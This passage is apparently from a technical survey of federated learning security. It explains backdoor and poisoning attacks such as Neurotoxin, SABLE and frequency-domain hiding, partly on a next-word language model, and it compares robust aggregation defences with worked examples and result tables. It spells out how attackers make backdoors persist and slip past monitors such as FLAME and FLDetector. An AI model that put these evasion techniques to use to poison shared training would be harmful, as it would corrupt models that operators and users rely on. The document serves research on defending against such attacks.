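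A backdoor usually fades after the attacker leaves, because honest clients keep training and overwrite the parameters that hold it. Attackers can slow this by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely see, known as edge cases. Zhang and colleagues describe two examples from earlier work, in which the model learns to label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, or a Swedish style of handwritten 7 as a 1. Few honest clients hold such pictures, so their training seldom corrects the error. Similarly, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that their backdoor for cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than the one for green cars, which they suspected were closer to the honest clients' own pictures.

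Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack makes backdoors with more common triggers last by choosing where in the model to store them. Most of the change in a training round falls on a small share of the parameters. The malicious client finds the k per cent of parameters that changed most in the last round and leaves them alone. Suppose five parameters changed by 0.90, 0.02, −0.70, 0.01 and 0.03. With k = 40, the client leaves the first and third untouched and trains the backdoor into the other three. In practice k is around 1, because the backdoor becomes hard to learn if too many parameters are off limits. The method adds one line of code to an existing attack.

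In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 per cent accuracy after 11 rounds, while one planted with Neurotoxin lasted 67 rounds. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and the Neurotoxin one 122. The server clipped long updates in every experiment. In the largest test, 150 of 300,000 updates came from malicious clients, and the backdoor lasted 154 rounds with Neurotoxin and 56 without it.

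Neurotoxin is more sensitive to random noise, which affects the parameters that honest clients change little as well as those they change most. When the server added noise, its backdoor lasted 41 rounds instead of 70, still longer than the ordinary backdoor's 13. Lian and colleagues found no benefit from their own adaptation of Neurotoxin, but they warn that it may be weaker than the tuned original.

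### Natural triggers against five aggregation rules

Many tests of defences use artificial patches as triggers, which may be easier to filter out than natural objects. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) instead uses objects that could appear in a real photograph, added to real pictures with an image-editing model. A hair-colour classifier outputs "black" when the picture includes sunglasses, and a traffic-sign classifier misclassifies a stop sign as a different sign when a small blue cap appears above it.

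The SABLE attack combines several of the ideas above. The malicious client trains on clean and edited versions of the same picture and pushes the model's internal representations of the two apart. A penalty keeps the local model's parameters close to the global model's, and a step borrowed from Neurotoxin reduces changes to the parameters that matter most for clean data.

The table compares SABLE with a plain attack that trains on the same kind of mixed data without SABLE's additions or any scaling. All figures are percentages. Two of the eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. The defence FLAME groups updates by direction, while FilterFL tries to identify and exclude their backdoor content. The hair-colour model is a ResNet-18 and the traffic-sign model is a VGG-16, both standard image classifiers.

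| Rule | Hair: accuracy, honest clients only | Hair: accuracy with SABLE | Hair: success, plain attack | Hair: success, SABLE | Signs: success, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 86.0 | 84.5 | 77.2 | 81.3 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 85.5 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 87.5 | 79.5 | 52.1 | 84.5 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 83.7 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 85.9 | 82.6 | 62.1 | 87.8 | 90.0 |

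SABLE's additions made the largest difference under Multi-Krum and FilterFL. Under Multi-Krum, they also lowered ordinary accuracy on the hair-colour task by eight points, which a server with a good reference run would detect. FLAME limited SABLE's success rate to about 60 per cent on that task, but failed almost completely on traffic signs. Even with only honest clients, FilterFL reached just 78.9 per cent accuracy on traffic signs, compared with 96.8 under FedAvg.

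The set-up favours the attacker because a quarter of the clients are malicious and none misses a round. In a separate test with ten clients, the attack's success rate rose steadily with the number of malicious clients, reaching 100 per cent with four under FedAvg, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum.

### The trace of a second task

Measuring the global model's accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, and testing each client's model separately does not help much, because honest clients can also submit inaccurate models. Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran 100 more training rounds, with no attacker, on an image model that already had 91 per cent accuracy. In that time, 28 of the 100 clients submitted at least one model with only 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, because their data were so uneven.

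But a backdoored update has to teach the model something that the honest updates do not, and this affects particular parts of the network. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that clustering updates by direction can catch both DBA and the distance-limited attack of Bhagoji and colleagues. The latter's updates stay close to the honest ones overall but differ noticeably in the output layer. *FedSurrogate* (2026) uses this concentration by comparing clients only on the layers that matter most to the backdoor. It then replaces those layers in a flagged client's model with the ones from a similar trusted client.

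Attackers can reduce the trace that a backdoor leaves in their updates. Qiao and colleagues' attack identifies the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor and moves their parameters towards those of a model that the attacker has trained honestly. Against the FLAME defence, it reached a success rate of 97.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST with 90.65 per cent ordinary accuracy. The attacker still has to hide a second task in its update, whereas a client that only wants more credit for the ordinary task may have no second task to hide.

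## Defences that compare the clients' updates with one another

A server does not know the right update for a round and can usually compare an update only with the other updates. It therefore assumes that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble one another, and it discards, shrinks or outvotes updates that do not fit. Many of these defences also need f, the maximum number of malicious clients to tolerate, which the server has to guess.

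Suppose a model has two parameters and five clients hold equal amounts of data. Four honest clients send the updates (1.3, 0.3), (0.7, 0.3), (1.3, −0.3) and (0.7, −0.3), whose mean is (1, 0). The fifth flips the sign of its update, enlarges it and sends (−3, 0). A plain average of all five gives (0.2, 0), so the model moves only a fifth as far as it should.

### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no weighted average with fixed weights can withstand even one malicious client. Choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others fails against two attackers working together. One sends an update so remote that it drags the average of all the updates far away, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest sum. If up to f of the n clients may be malicious, the server could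 instead look for the n − f updates that lie closest together, but it would have to check every group of that size, and the number of groups grows exponentially.

Krum excludes outlying updates by scoring each update and adopting only the one with the lowest score. An update's score is the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With n = 5 and f = 1, each score uses two neighbours. The client at (1.3, 0.3) has two neighbours at a squared distance of 0.36 each, so its score is 0.72, and by symmetry the other honest clients score the same. The attacker's nearest neighbours are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.3), each at a squared distance of 13.78, so it scores 27.56. Krum breaks the tie among the honest clients by taking the one with the smallest identifier, here (1.3, 0.3).

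The proof that Krum works requires more than 2f + 2 clients when f of them are attackers, so at least five are needed to tolerate one attacker. It also assumes that the honest updates are IID and that their mean is long compared with their spread. With 100 clients, 10 of them attackers, the mean has to be about 21 times as long as an honest update's typical distance from it. The mean shrinks late in training, so this condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues therefore prove only that the model reaches a region where the error hardly changes in any direction.

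A cleverer attacker can defeat Krum even in the five-client example. If it sends (0.2, 0), its two nearest neighbours each lie at a squared distance of 0.34, so it scores 0.68. The honest clients at (0.7, ±0.3) now score 0.70 and the other two still score 0.72, so Krum adopts the malicious update. The model moves by (0.2, 0), the same shift the crude attacker caused under plain averaging.

Krum also discards every client's update but one. Multi-Krum instead averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof for a variant that reruns Krum m times, but left open the version that computes the scores only once. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues proved in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) that this second version is robust for any m up to n − f. With m = 4, Multi-Krum drops the crude attacker and returns the mean of the honest updates. Against the attacker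 at (0.2, 0), it drops an honest client instead.

### Median, trimmed mean and geometric median

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. For the first parameter, the five clients' values are −3, 0.7, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.3, so the median is 0.7. A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end averages 0.7, 0.7 and 1.3, which gives 0.9. Both rules return 0 for the second parameter.

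The median breaks down once half the clients are malicious, because the middle value can then be one of theirs. The trimmed mean breaks down when there are more attackers than values dropped at each end. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that, below those limits and when all clients' data follow the same distribution, the trimmed mean comes about as close to the best model as any method can. Apart from logarithmic factors, its error is proportional to α/√s + 1/√(sn), where α is the share of malicious clients, s is the number of examples each client holds and n is the number of clients. The median needs weaker assumptions about the data but adds an error of order 1/s.

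Treating parameters separately weakens a defence in large models, because an attacker can shift each of the d parameters by an unremarkable amount and the shifts add up to a distance √d times as large. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) finds that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the honest distribution, both rules can be worse than the best possible estimator by this factor, which is 1,000 for a model with a million parameters.

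The geometric median treats each update as a whole. It is the point with the smallest sum of distances (not squared distances) to all the updates. Each update in effect pulls on this point with the same force, however far away it is, so a distant attacker gains nothing by sending a more extreme update. In the example the geometric median is about (0.81, 0), and it would stay there if the attacker sent (−3000, 0). This method also needs an honest majority.

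The table shows how far each rule's result lies from the honest mean under the two attacks.

| Rule | Attacker sends (−3, 0) | Attacker sends (0.2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Krum | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric median | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last three rules give the same result in both columns because they respond to which side of the honest clients' updates the attacker's update is on, and hardly at all to how far away it is. This protects the model from extreme values, but it also lets an attacker move its update close to the honest ones without losing any influence.

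### Bulyan

Bulyan combines selection with trimming to stop an update that passes the distance test from carrying an extreme value in a single parameter. The server repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum and moves the chosen update to a shortlist, until the shortlist holds n − 2f updates. According to *FedGraM* (2025), the server then finds the median of the shortlisted values for each parameter and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

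Bulyan requires at least 4f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, so it needs seven to tolerate one. It also discards many of the values that clients send. With 100 clients and f = 20, the server shortlists 60 updates and averages 20 values per parameter. With f = 24, the maximum for 100 clients, it averages four. Baruch and colleagues observe that small shifts that get past both Krum and the trimmed mean will also get past Bulyan, because it combines the two.

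### Clipping and trimming by distance

Norm clipping, which counters model replacement, ignores an update's direction. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, write the rule, with random noise added to the average, as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η [ Σₖ nₖ Δₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖ / M) / Σₖ nₖ + noise ]

M is the length limit, η is the server's learning rate, and the noise added to each parameter has standard deviation σM. With M = 1 and no noise, the limit shortens the attacker's (−3, 0) to (−1, 0) and slightly shortens the two longer honest updates. The average is then (0.47, 0), which is better than 0.2 but still less than half the honest mean.

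Clipping doesn't assume a maximum number of attackers, and its protection weakens gradually as their share of the total weight grows. If that share is α and the server clips updates to length M, the attackers can move the average by at most αM in a direction of their choice each round. M is hard to choose because a high limit lets through large malicious updates, while a low one also shortens honest updates and slows training.

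Another approach removes whole updates that lie far from a centre. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues proposed a version for poisoned training data that drops examples too far from the centre of their class. In federated learning, the server computes a centre from the updates, drops the f updates furthest from it and averages the rest.

This method works against attackers whose updates stand out, but it can fail when the centre is misplaced. If the server uses the mean, enough attackers with distant updates can pull the centre towards themselves. The median moves less but can still lie to one side of the honest updates. In the example with the attacker at (0.2, 0), the median is (0.7, 0). The attacker is 0.5 from the median and the honest clients at (1.3, ±0.3) are 0.67 from it, so the server drops an honest client and keeps the attacker.

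### FoolsGold and FLAME

FoolsGold looks for updates that are too similar. An attacker who runs many clients for one goal tends to send updates that point the same way, while honest clients with different data send updates that point in various directions. The server therefore gives each client a weight between 0 and 1, which is lower if the client's updates have a high cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors align) with another client's. Two clients that send identical updates both receive a weight of 0.

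FoolsGold sets no limit on the number of attackers, but it fails if honest clients' updates resemble one another. Ozdayi and colleagues found that when the honest clients' data were similar, it gave every client nearly the same weight throughout training. A lone attacker is even harder to catch, because it has no accomplice to resemble. In the five-client example, each honest update has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with another honest update, and the attacker's update, (−3, 0), points away from all of them. FoolsGold would therefore mark down the four honest clients and leave the attacker at full weight.

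FLAME, designed mainly against backdoors, instead treats similarity as a sign of honesty. The server first groups the clients by the angles between their models, and keeps a group only if it contains more than half of them. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, which limits any attacker that scaled up its update. After averaging, it adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. FLAME would reject the client at (−3, 0), but no check on direction could flag the one at (0.2, 0), because its update points in exactly the same direction as the honest mean.

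FLAME depends on an honest majority whose updates point roughly the same way. Attackers can exploit this by keeping their updates within the range of honest directions, as the SABLE backdoor evidently did on traffic signs.

### What the guarantee promises

Theorists express the strength of an aggregation rule as a bound on its error. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) call a rule F (f, κ)-robust if, for any n updates and any group S of n − f of them,

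‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1 / |S|) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the group's mean and the sum runs over the group. Because the inequality holds for every group of that size, it holds for the honest clients, whoever they are. The right-hand side is κ times the honest spread, so the result can lie far from the honest mean only if honest clients differ a lot from one another.

In the five-client example, each honest update is at squared distance 0.18 from the honest mean, so the spread is 0.18. Bareilles and colleagues prove that κ is at most (√2 + 1)² (n − f) / (n − 2f) for a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour than the original. With five clients this bound is about 7.8, so the result may lie up to √(7.8 × 0.18) ≈ 1.2 from the honest mean. The honest mean has length 1, so the guarantee does not exclude a step backwards.

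The guarantee is more useful when attackers are few. For 100 clients and f = 10, the same paper's formulas give κ between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. Allouah and colleagues derived κ for several rules up to constant factors, which gives the following values for 100 clients.

| Rule | Formula, with r = f / (n − 2f) | f = 10 | f = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
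| Trimmed mean | r(1 + r) | 0.14 | 6 |
| Krum | 1 + r | 1.13 | 3 |
| Median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 9 |
| Geometric median | (1 + r)² | 1.27 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.13 | 2 |

As f falls to zero, only the trimmed mean's κ also falls to zero, because the trimmed mean becomes a plain average. Krum still returns a single client's update, and the median of uneven values still differs from their mean, so both lose accuracy even without an attacker.

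The lower limit in the last row holds because the rule cannot tell which client is malicious. Suppose four of five clients send 0 for some parameter and the fifth sends 1. If the fifth is malicious, the honest clients' spread is zero, so the rule must return 0 to meet the guarantee. If the malicious client is instead one of those that sent 0, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. Returning 0 then gives a squared error of 0.0625, which is one third of the spread, and r is also one third for n = 5 and f = 1.

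### Honest clients with unusual data

The fifth client in that example could be the hospital with the rare disease. The server would receive the same five numbers, so a rule that reliably resists an attacker must also ignore the hospital. The median, Krum and the trimmed mean all return 0, so the parameter the hospital is trying to adjust never changes.

Non-IID data also loosen the bound itself. Allouah and colleagues let G² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean gradient. For a common form of robust training they prove that, after T rounds,

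‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + C / T

where L is the honest clients' average loss, ∇L(θ) is its gradient at the final model and C is a constant that depends on the starting point. The gradient should be zero when training is complete. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first, so the attackers can permanently keep the model some way from where the honest clients would have taken it. No algorithm can escape this, because the unavoidable error is itself proportional to (f/n)G². If the clients' gradients lie twice as far apart, this remaining error is four times as large. For some simple problems, such as fitting a line by least squares, no fixed G exists at all, and *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a limit that grows with the gradient instead.

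The bound also applies only to the aggregate, so a client that raises its contribution score while staying within the spread of the honest clients' updates does not violate it.

Allouah and colleagues reduce κ to the best possible order with nearest-neighbour mixing. Before applying any of the rules above, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. In the five-client example with the attacker at (−3, 0), the four updates nearest to each honest client are the four honest ones, so all four become (1, 0), and Krum or the median then returns exactly the honest mean. Mixing does not help the unusual hospital. Its value of 1 becomes 0.25, the others stay at 0, and the median is still 0.

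These losses can be large. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients and no attacker. Plain averaging reached 82.0 per cent accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2, Krum 73.5 and the median 62.1. On a news-recommendation task, they measured the chance that the model ranks an article the user clicked above one the user ignored, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. Plain averaging reached 65.2 per cent, the median 54.1 and Krum 52.9.

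### FoundationFL

If uneven honest updates are the problem, the server can try to make the set of updates more uniform before it applies a robust rule. FoundationFL, proposed in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025), does this by adding copies of one client's update, then applying the existing median or trimmed-mean rule.

To choose the update, the server forms one extreme vector from the largest value that any client sent for each parameter and another from the smallest. It picks the update farthest from its nearer extreme. In the five-client example, the extremes are (1.3, 0.3) and (−3, −0.3). The attacker's update is only 0.3 from one of them, while (0.7, −0.3) is 0.85 from its nearer one, so the server picks (0.7, −0.3). It then adds copies of this update, by default half as many as there are clients, and applies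 the median or the trimmed mean to the enlarged set.

The table gives error rates in per cent on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and moderately non-IID data. The Trim and Krum attacks are the 2019 attacks fitted to specific defences, Trim to the trimmed mean or the median and Krum to the Krum defence.

| Rule | No attack | Trim attack | Krum attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
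| FedAvg | 5 | 32 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Krum | 10 | 10 | 90 | 11 | 11 |
| Median | 5 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Trimmed mean | 6 | 27 | 8 | 19 | 13 |
| FoolsGold | 9 | 37 | 12 | 25 | 22 |
| FLAME | 7 | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| FoundationFL with median | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| FoundationFL with trimmed mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Krum withstood every attack tested except the one designed against it. When each client had only four of the ten digits, the error under the Trim attack was 58 per cent with the median alone and 11 per cent with FoundationFL and the median. FoundationFL also stopped backdoors on CIFAR-10. The distributed backdoor attack's success rate was 96 per cent with the trimmed mean alone and 1 per cent once the server added the copies.

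FoundationFL can copy a malicious client's update. When the server used only the chosen update and skipped the robust rule, the error reached 91 per cent under the Krum attack, which implies that the server sometimes chose a malicious client. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, 50 copies of a malicious update would bring the malicious total to 70 out of 150, still a minority that the median can withstand. With 25 or more malicious clients, malicious updates would no longer be a minority. FoundationFL nonetheless kept the error at 12 per cent or less with 45 malicious clients, so the server probably chose honest updates most of the time in those runs.

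The theory supports the method less well than the experiments do. The convergence proof assumes that the server generates the extra updates from its own clean dataset, but the method does not use one. The threat model assumes that the attacker can see every client's update and knows the aggregation rule, but does not know the extra copies. An attacker who also knew the selection procedure could work out which update the server would copy, and could try to get a malicious one chosen.

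### EnCAgg

EnCAgg does not assume that most clients are honest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues designed it for attackers who poison some rounds and behave honestly in others, so that the malicious share of clients changes from round to round. The method assumes that this share is unknown to the server, but that at least two clients are known to be honest.

In each round the server uses principal component analysis to project all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most. It then groups the projected points with DBSCAN, which joins points within a set radius of one another and labels isolated points as noise. The server sets the radius to a value near the lower end of the range of distances between the known honest clients. It identifies the honest group by its closeness to two of those clients, and drops any member more than three radii from every known honest client. This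 prevents attackers from forming a chain of updates, each close to the next, that leads away from the honest group.

Updates from honest clients with unusual data are often treated as noise at this stage. To recover them, a small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group, and the server groups the updates again with these points included. An isolated honest update may now connect to the group through an artificial point. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain.

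The table gives accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. The malicious shares are upper limits, because each attacker decides in every round whether to attack. The defence FLGuardian groups updates layer by layer.

| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0 | 37.1 | 16.8 |
| Krum | 73.5 | 73.3 | 17.2 |
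| Median | 62.1 | 31.9 | 16.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2 | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| FLTrust | 80.6 | 56.5 | 20.2 |
| FLGuardian | 81.4 | 80.4 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.6 | 81.0 | 80.7 |

EnCAgg is only slightly better than FLGuardian when 10 per cent of clients are malicious. Its main advantage is at 60 per cent, where every rule that relies on a majority fails but the server can still use the known honest clients to identify which group to keep.

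EnCAgg's two-dimensional projection discards millions of directions in which an attacker could hide a harmful change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested this weakness with an attacker that knows the rule and the honest updates. The attacker places its update near the honest group in the projection and adds its harmful change in the discarded directions. With up to 60 per cent malicious clients, EnCAgg's accuracy was 94.7 per cent, and no other rule exceeded 76.1 per cent. One reason may be that a large change in a discarded direction increases the variation there, so the next projection is more likely to include it.

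Removing the network that generates artificial points lowered performance on the news task by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the projection. When a large share of clients is malicious, most of the protection comes from knowing which clients are honest. A company that runs some of the clients has that knowledge, but a consortium of competitors may have no member whose honesty everyone accepts. The choice of reference clients also determines which unusual updates are kept, because an honest hospital whose patients differ from those of the reference hospitals may still fall outside the group.

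## Defences that use past rounds, held-out data or the model's internals

A server that does not know in advance which clients are honest can look beyond the current round's updates. It can compare a client with the client's own past, with an update the server computes on trusted data, or with how other clients' models behave on the same inputs. In principle, some of these defences can work when most clients are malicious.

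### Predicting a client's next update

An honest client trains on the same data in every round, so its update should change only because the global model has changed. A client that invents its updates tends to break this pattern. *FLDetector* (2022) describes a way to find such clients and remove them from training. The server predicts client k's update in round t from the client's previous one:

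Δ̂ₖ(t) = Δₖ(t−1) + H (wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

H is an estimate of how much updates change when the model changes, which the server computes from the models and updates of recent rounds. Suppose a model has one parameter, H is −0.5 and the parameter has just risen by 0.20. The server then expects each client's update to change by −0.5 × 0.20 = −0.10. For an honest client that last sent 0.30, it predicts 0.20. The client sends 0.22, so the error is 0.02. A client that flips the sign of every update would have sent −0.30 last time and would send −0.22 now. The server predicts −0.40, so the error is 0.18.

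The server averages each client's errors over several rounds. If the averages fall into distinct groups, it splits the clients in two, treats the group with the larger errors as malicious, removes that group and restarts training.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) tested FLDetector after adding slight noise to the images or labels. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it caught every malicious client and flagged no honest one. On FEMNIST, where honest clients' updates differ more from one another, it flagged no clients, so all the malicious ones stayed in training.

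Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector. The malicious client computes the same prediction as the server, adds a harmful shift as long as the clients' average prediction error, and sends the result. They tested the attack on four datasets with two training methods and four shares of malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some attackers in 30 of the 32 cases and all of them in 20. The tests assume that the attacker sees the honest clients' updates, and they measure only detection, not how much the small shifts damaged the model.

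FLDetector also cannot detect data poisoning, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, because a client that tampers with its data and then trains as instructed sends updates as consistent as an honest client's. It needs a history of each client's updates too, so it does not suit phones that take part only once.

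### A reference update from the server's own data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server collect a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and train on it in every round just as a client would. The result is a reference update Δ₀. The server gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, or zero if that is negative:

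TSₖ = max(0, cos(Δₖ, Δ₀))

It then rescales every update to the length of Δ₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights.

Suppose the server computes the reference (1, 0) in the five-client example from the previous section. The honest clients get trust scores of 0.97 or 0.92. The crude attacker at (−3, 0) gets zero, and the model moves by (0.95, 0). The subtler attacker at (0.2, 0), whose update Krum adopted, gets a trust score of 1, higher than any honest client's. It does no harm, because the server scales its update up to (1, 0). But this scaling also lets a client send a tiny update in the right direction and get as much weight as a client that did the full training. An attacker can still shift the second parameter, where the honest clients' average is zero. An update at 45 degrees to the reference gets a score of 0.71 and moves that parameter by 0.11.

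Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20 per cent malicious clients. Under untargeted attacks, its error rate was at most four percentage points above that of plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack tailored to the trimmed mean gave an error rate of 72 per cent under the trimmed mean and 20 per cent under FLTrust. On every dataset, FLTrust also withstood an attack optimised against it by an attacker with full knowledge, with at least 40 per cent of clients malicious. The clients' data still helped, as FLTrust had an error rate of 5 per cent on MNIST, compared with 21 per cent for a model trained only on the server's 100 examples.

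FLTrust fails when the server's data are unlike the clients'. With a balanced reference set on CIFAR-10, the highest error under any attack was 20 per cent. It rose to 27 per cent when 40 per cent of the reference examples came from one class, and to 68 per cent when 60 per cent did. With 80 per cent from one class, the model did no better than guessing, even without an attacker. The proof that FLTrust converges assumes that the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning. A consortium would also have to agree on who supplies the reference data, because a member that controlled them could decide which updates count as trustworthy.

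### Measuring the loss on held-out data

The server can test what each update does to the model instead of comparing updates. Fang and colleagues suggested this in their 2019 study of fitted attacks. The server builds the global model with and without a given update and tests both versions on a validation set. It removes the updates that do the most harm, judged by either the loss (the quantity that training reduces) or the error rate. Cao and colleagues note that these checks were ineffective in many of the cases Fang's team tried.

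Zeno, a 2019 rule by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, who also devised inner-product manipulation, scores each update by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample of the server's data, minus a penalty for length:

score(Δ) = L(w) − L(w + Δ) − ρ‖Δ‖²

Suppose the current loss is 0.50 and ρ is 0.01. An honest update of length 1 that lowers the loss to 0.44 scores 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. A malicious update of length 3 that raises the loss to 0.70 scores −0.20 − 0.09 = −0.29. The server drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. The server tests each update on its own data, so it does not need an honest majority, but it must drop at least as many updates as there are attackers.

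Loss checks only detect harm that shows up on the server's examples, so a backdoor can pass, as Bhagoji and colleagues' attack did. Honest clients can also fail these checks. If a hospital's update teaches the model to recognise a rare disease but makes it slightly worse on common ones, the update will score badly on a validation set that contains only the common ones.

Servers also use the comparison with and without a client to decide how much credit the client deserves. A client that looks valuable on the validation set therefore passes the loss check for the same reason it earns a high score.

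### Looking inside the clients' models

DeepSight, a defence against backdoors, examines the output layer, the final parameters, which produce a score for each class. A client that trains mostly on one class changes mainly the parameters for that class. Backdoor clients often train heavily on the attacker's chosen label, so the server treats a concentrated change as suspicious. The server also feeds random inputs to the clients' models, because models trained on similar data tend to respond similarly. It groups the clients by these measurements and rejects any group with too many suspicious members. *Venomancer* (2024), which presents a backdoor attack, tested DeepSight with 20,000 random inputs for each of three random seeds and a threshold of one third. An honest client that holds only one or two classes also produces a concentrated change, and an attacker can avoid producing one by mixing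 in plenty of ordinary examples.

GradCAM-AE and LayerCAM-AE use heat maps that show which image regions influenced a model's prediction. The server runs every client's model on the same images and draws a heat map for each. It then passes the maps through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, which makes unusual maps stand out, and flags the clients they came from. LayerCAM-AE uses more detailed maps and reduces false alarms by flagging a client only if its maps look suspicious over several rounds.

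SHERPA applies the same idea to SHAP values, which measure how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. A model trained on flipped labels relies on features differently from one trained on correct labels, so the server computes SHAP values for each client's model and looks for clients that form a separate group.

Both approaches assume that honest models rely on similar features. If one hospital's scanner produces different images from the others', its model may rely on different image regions for legitimate reasons. An attacker could also add a term to its training objective that keeps its model's heat maps close to those of the global model, as other attackers already do with distance.

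### Tracing the culprits after a wrong prediction

Jia and colleagues' method, FLForensics, starts after a backdoor has succeeded. During training, the server stores the global model and the clients' updates from some of the rounds. Later, someone finds an input x that the finished model wrongly labels y. The server then estimates how much each client contributed to the mistake:

sₖ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · Δₖ(t)

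Here ℓ(x, y; wₜ) is the model's loss on x if y is the right answer, αₜ is the server's learning rate and the sum is over the stored rounds. Each term estimates how far the client's update alone would have moved the model towards the mistake, so sₖ is in effect a contribution score for one wrong answer.

Honest clients with many examples of class y also score highly, because their training makes the model more likely to predict y for any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, for an unrelated input, such as random noise, with the same label y. Honest clients with many examples of y tend to score highly on both inputs, while malicious clients score highly only on x.

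The server groups clients by the two scores, s and s′, and keeps the groups whose average s is positive. It then flags any kept group whose ratio s′/s is no higher than the ratio for all kept groups combined. Suppose ten malicious clients average s = 4 and s′ = 1, and ten honest clients average s = 3 and s′ = 6. The combined ratio is (10 + 60)/(40 + 30) = 1. The server flags the malicious group, whose ratio is 0.25, but not the honest group, whose ratio is 2.

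Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics on five datasets and three backdoor attacks, and it classified at least 95 per cent of clients correctly in all 15 combinations. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged 10 to 16 per cent of honest clients in 13 of them. The stored rounds took up about 15 gigabytes for a small image model with 100 clients.

The method needs a known wrong prediction that the attacker intended. It does not work for untargeted attacks, because the errors they cause look like ordinary errors. It also missed 35 per cent of the malicious clients when each attacked in only a fifth of the rounds, although the backdoor worked only 20 per cent of the time at that rate. A client that only inflates its contribution score may cause no such wrong prediction, so the server would have nothing to trace.

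### Results that depend on the test

The table shows, in percentages, how three of these defences performed in Jia and colleagues' experiments, which used non-IID data and 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. In the scaling attack, malicious clients train on backdoored data and can enlarge their updates before sending them, but in these experiments they did not enlarge them. The second attack hides a backdoor in the small shifts of A Little Is Enough, and the third uses rare inputs. Sentiment140 is a set of tweets labelled positive or negative.

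| Dataset and attack | Backdoor success, plain average | Backdoor success, FLTrust | FLDetector: honest flagged | FLDetector: malicious missed | FLForensics: honest flagged | FLForensics: malicious missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, scaling | 68 | 64 | 54 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small shifts | 96 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, rare inputs | 17 | 6 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
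| MNIST, small shifts | 94 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MNIST, rare inputs | 99 | 58 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentiment140, scaling | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 3 | 0 |

FLDetector flagged every honest client and no malicious one when the shifts were small, on both image datasets, so it must have separated the two groups perfectly and then labelled the wrong one malicious. The attackers' updates are built from averages, which probably makes them easier to predict than those of a real client with its own uneven data.

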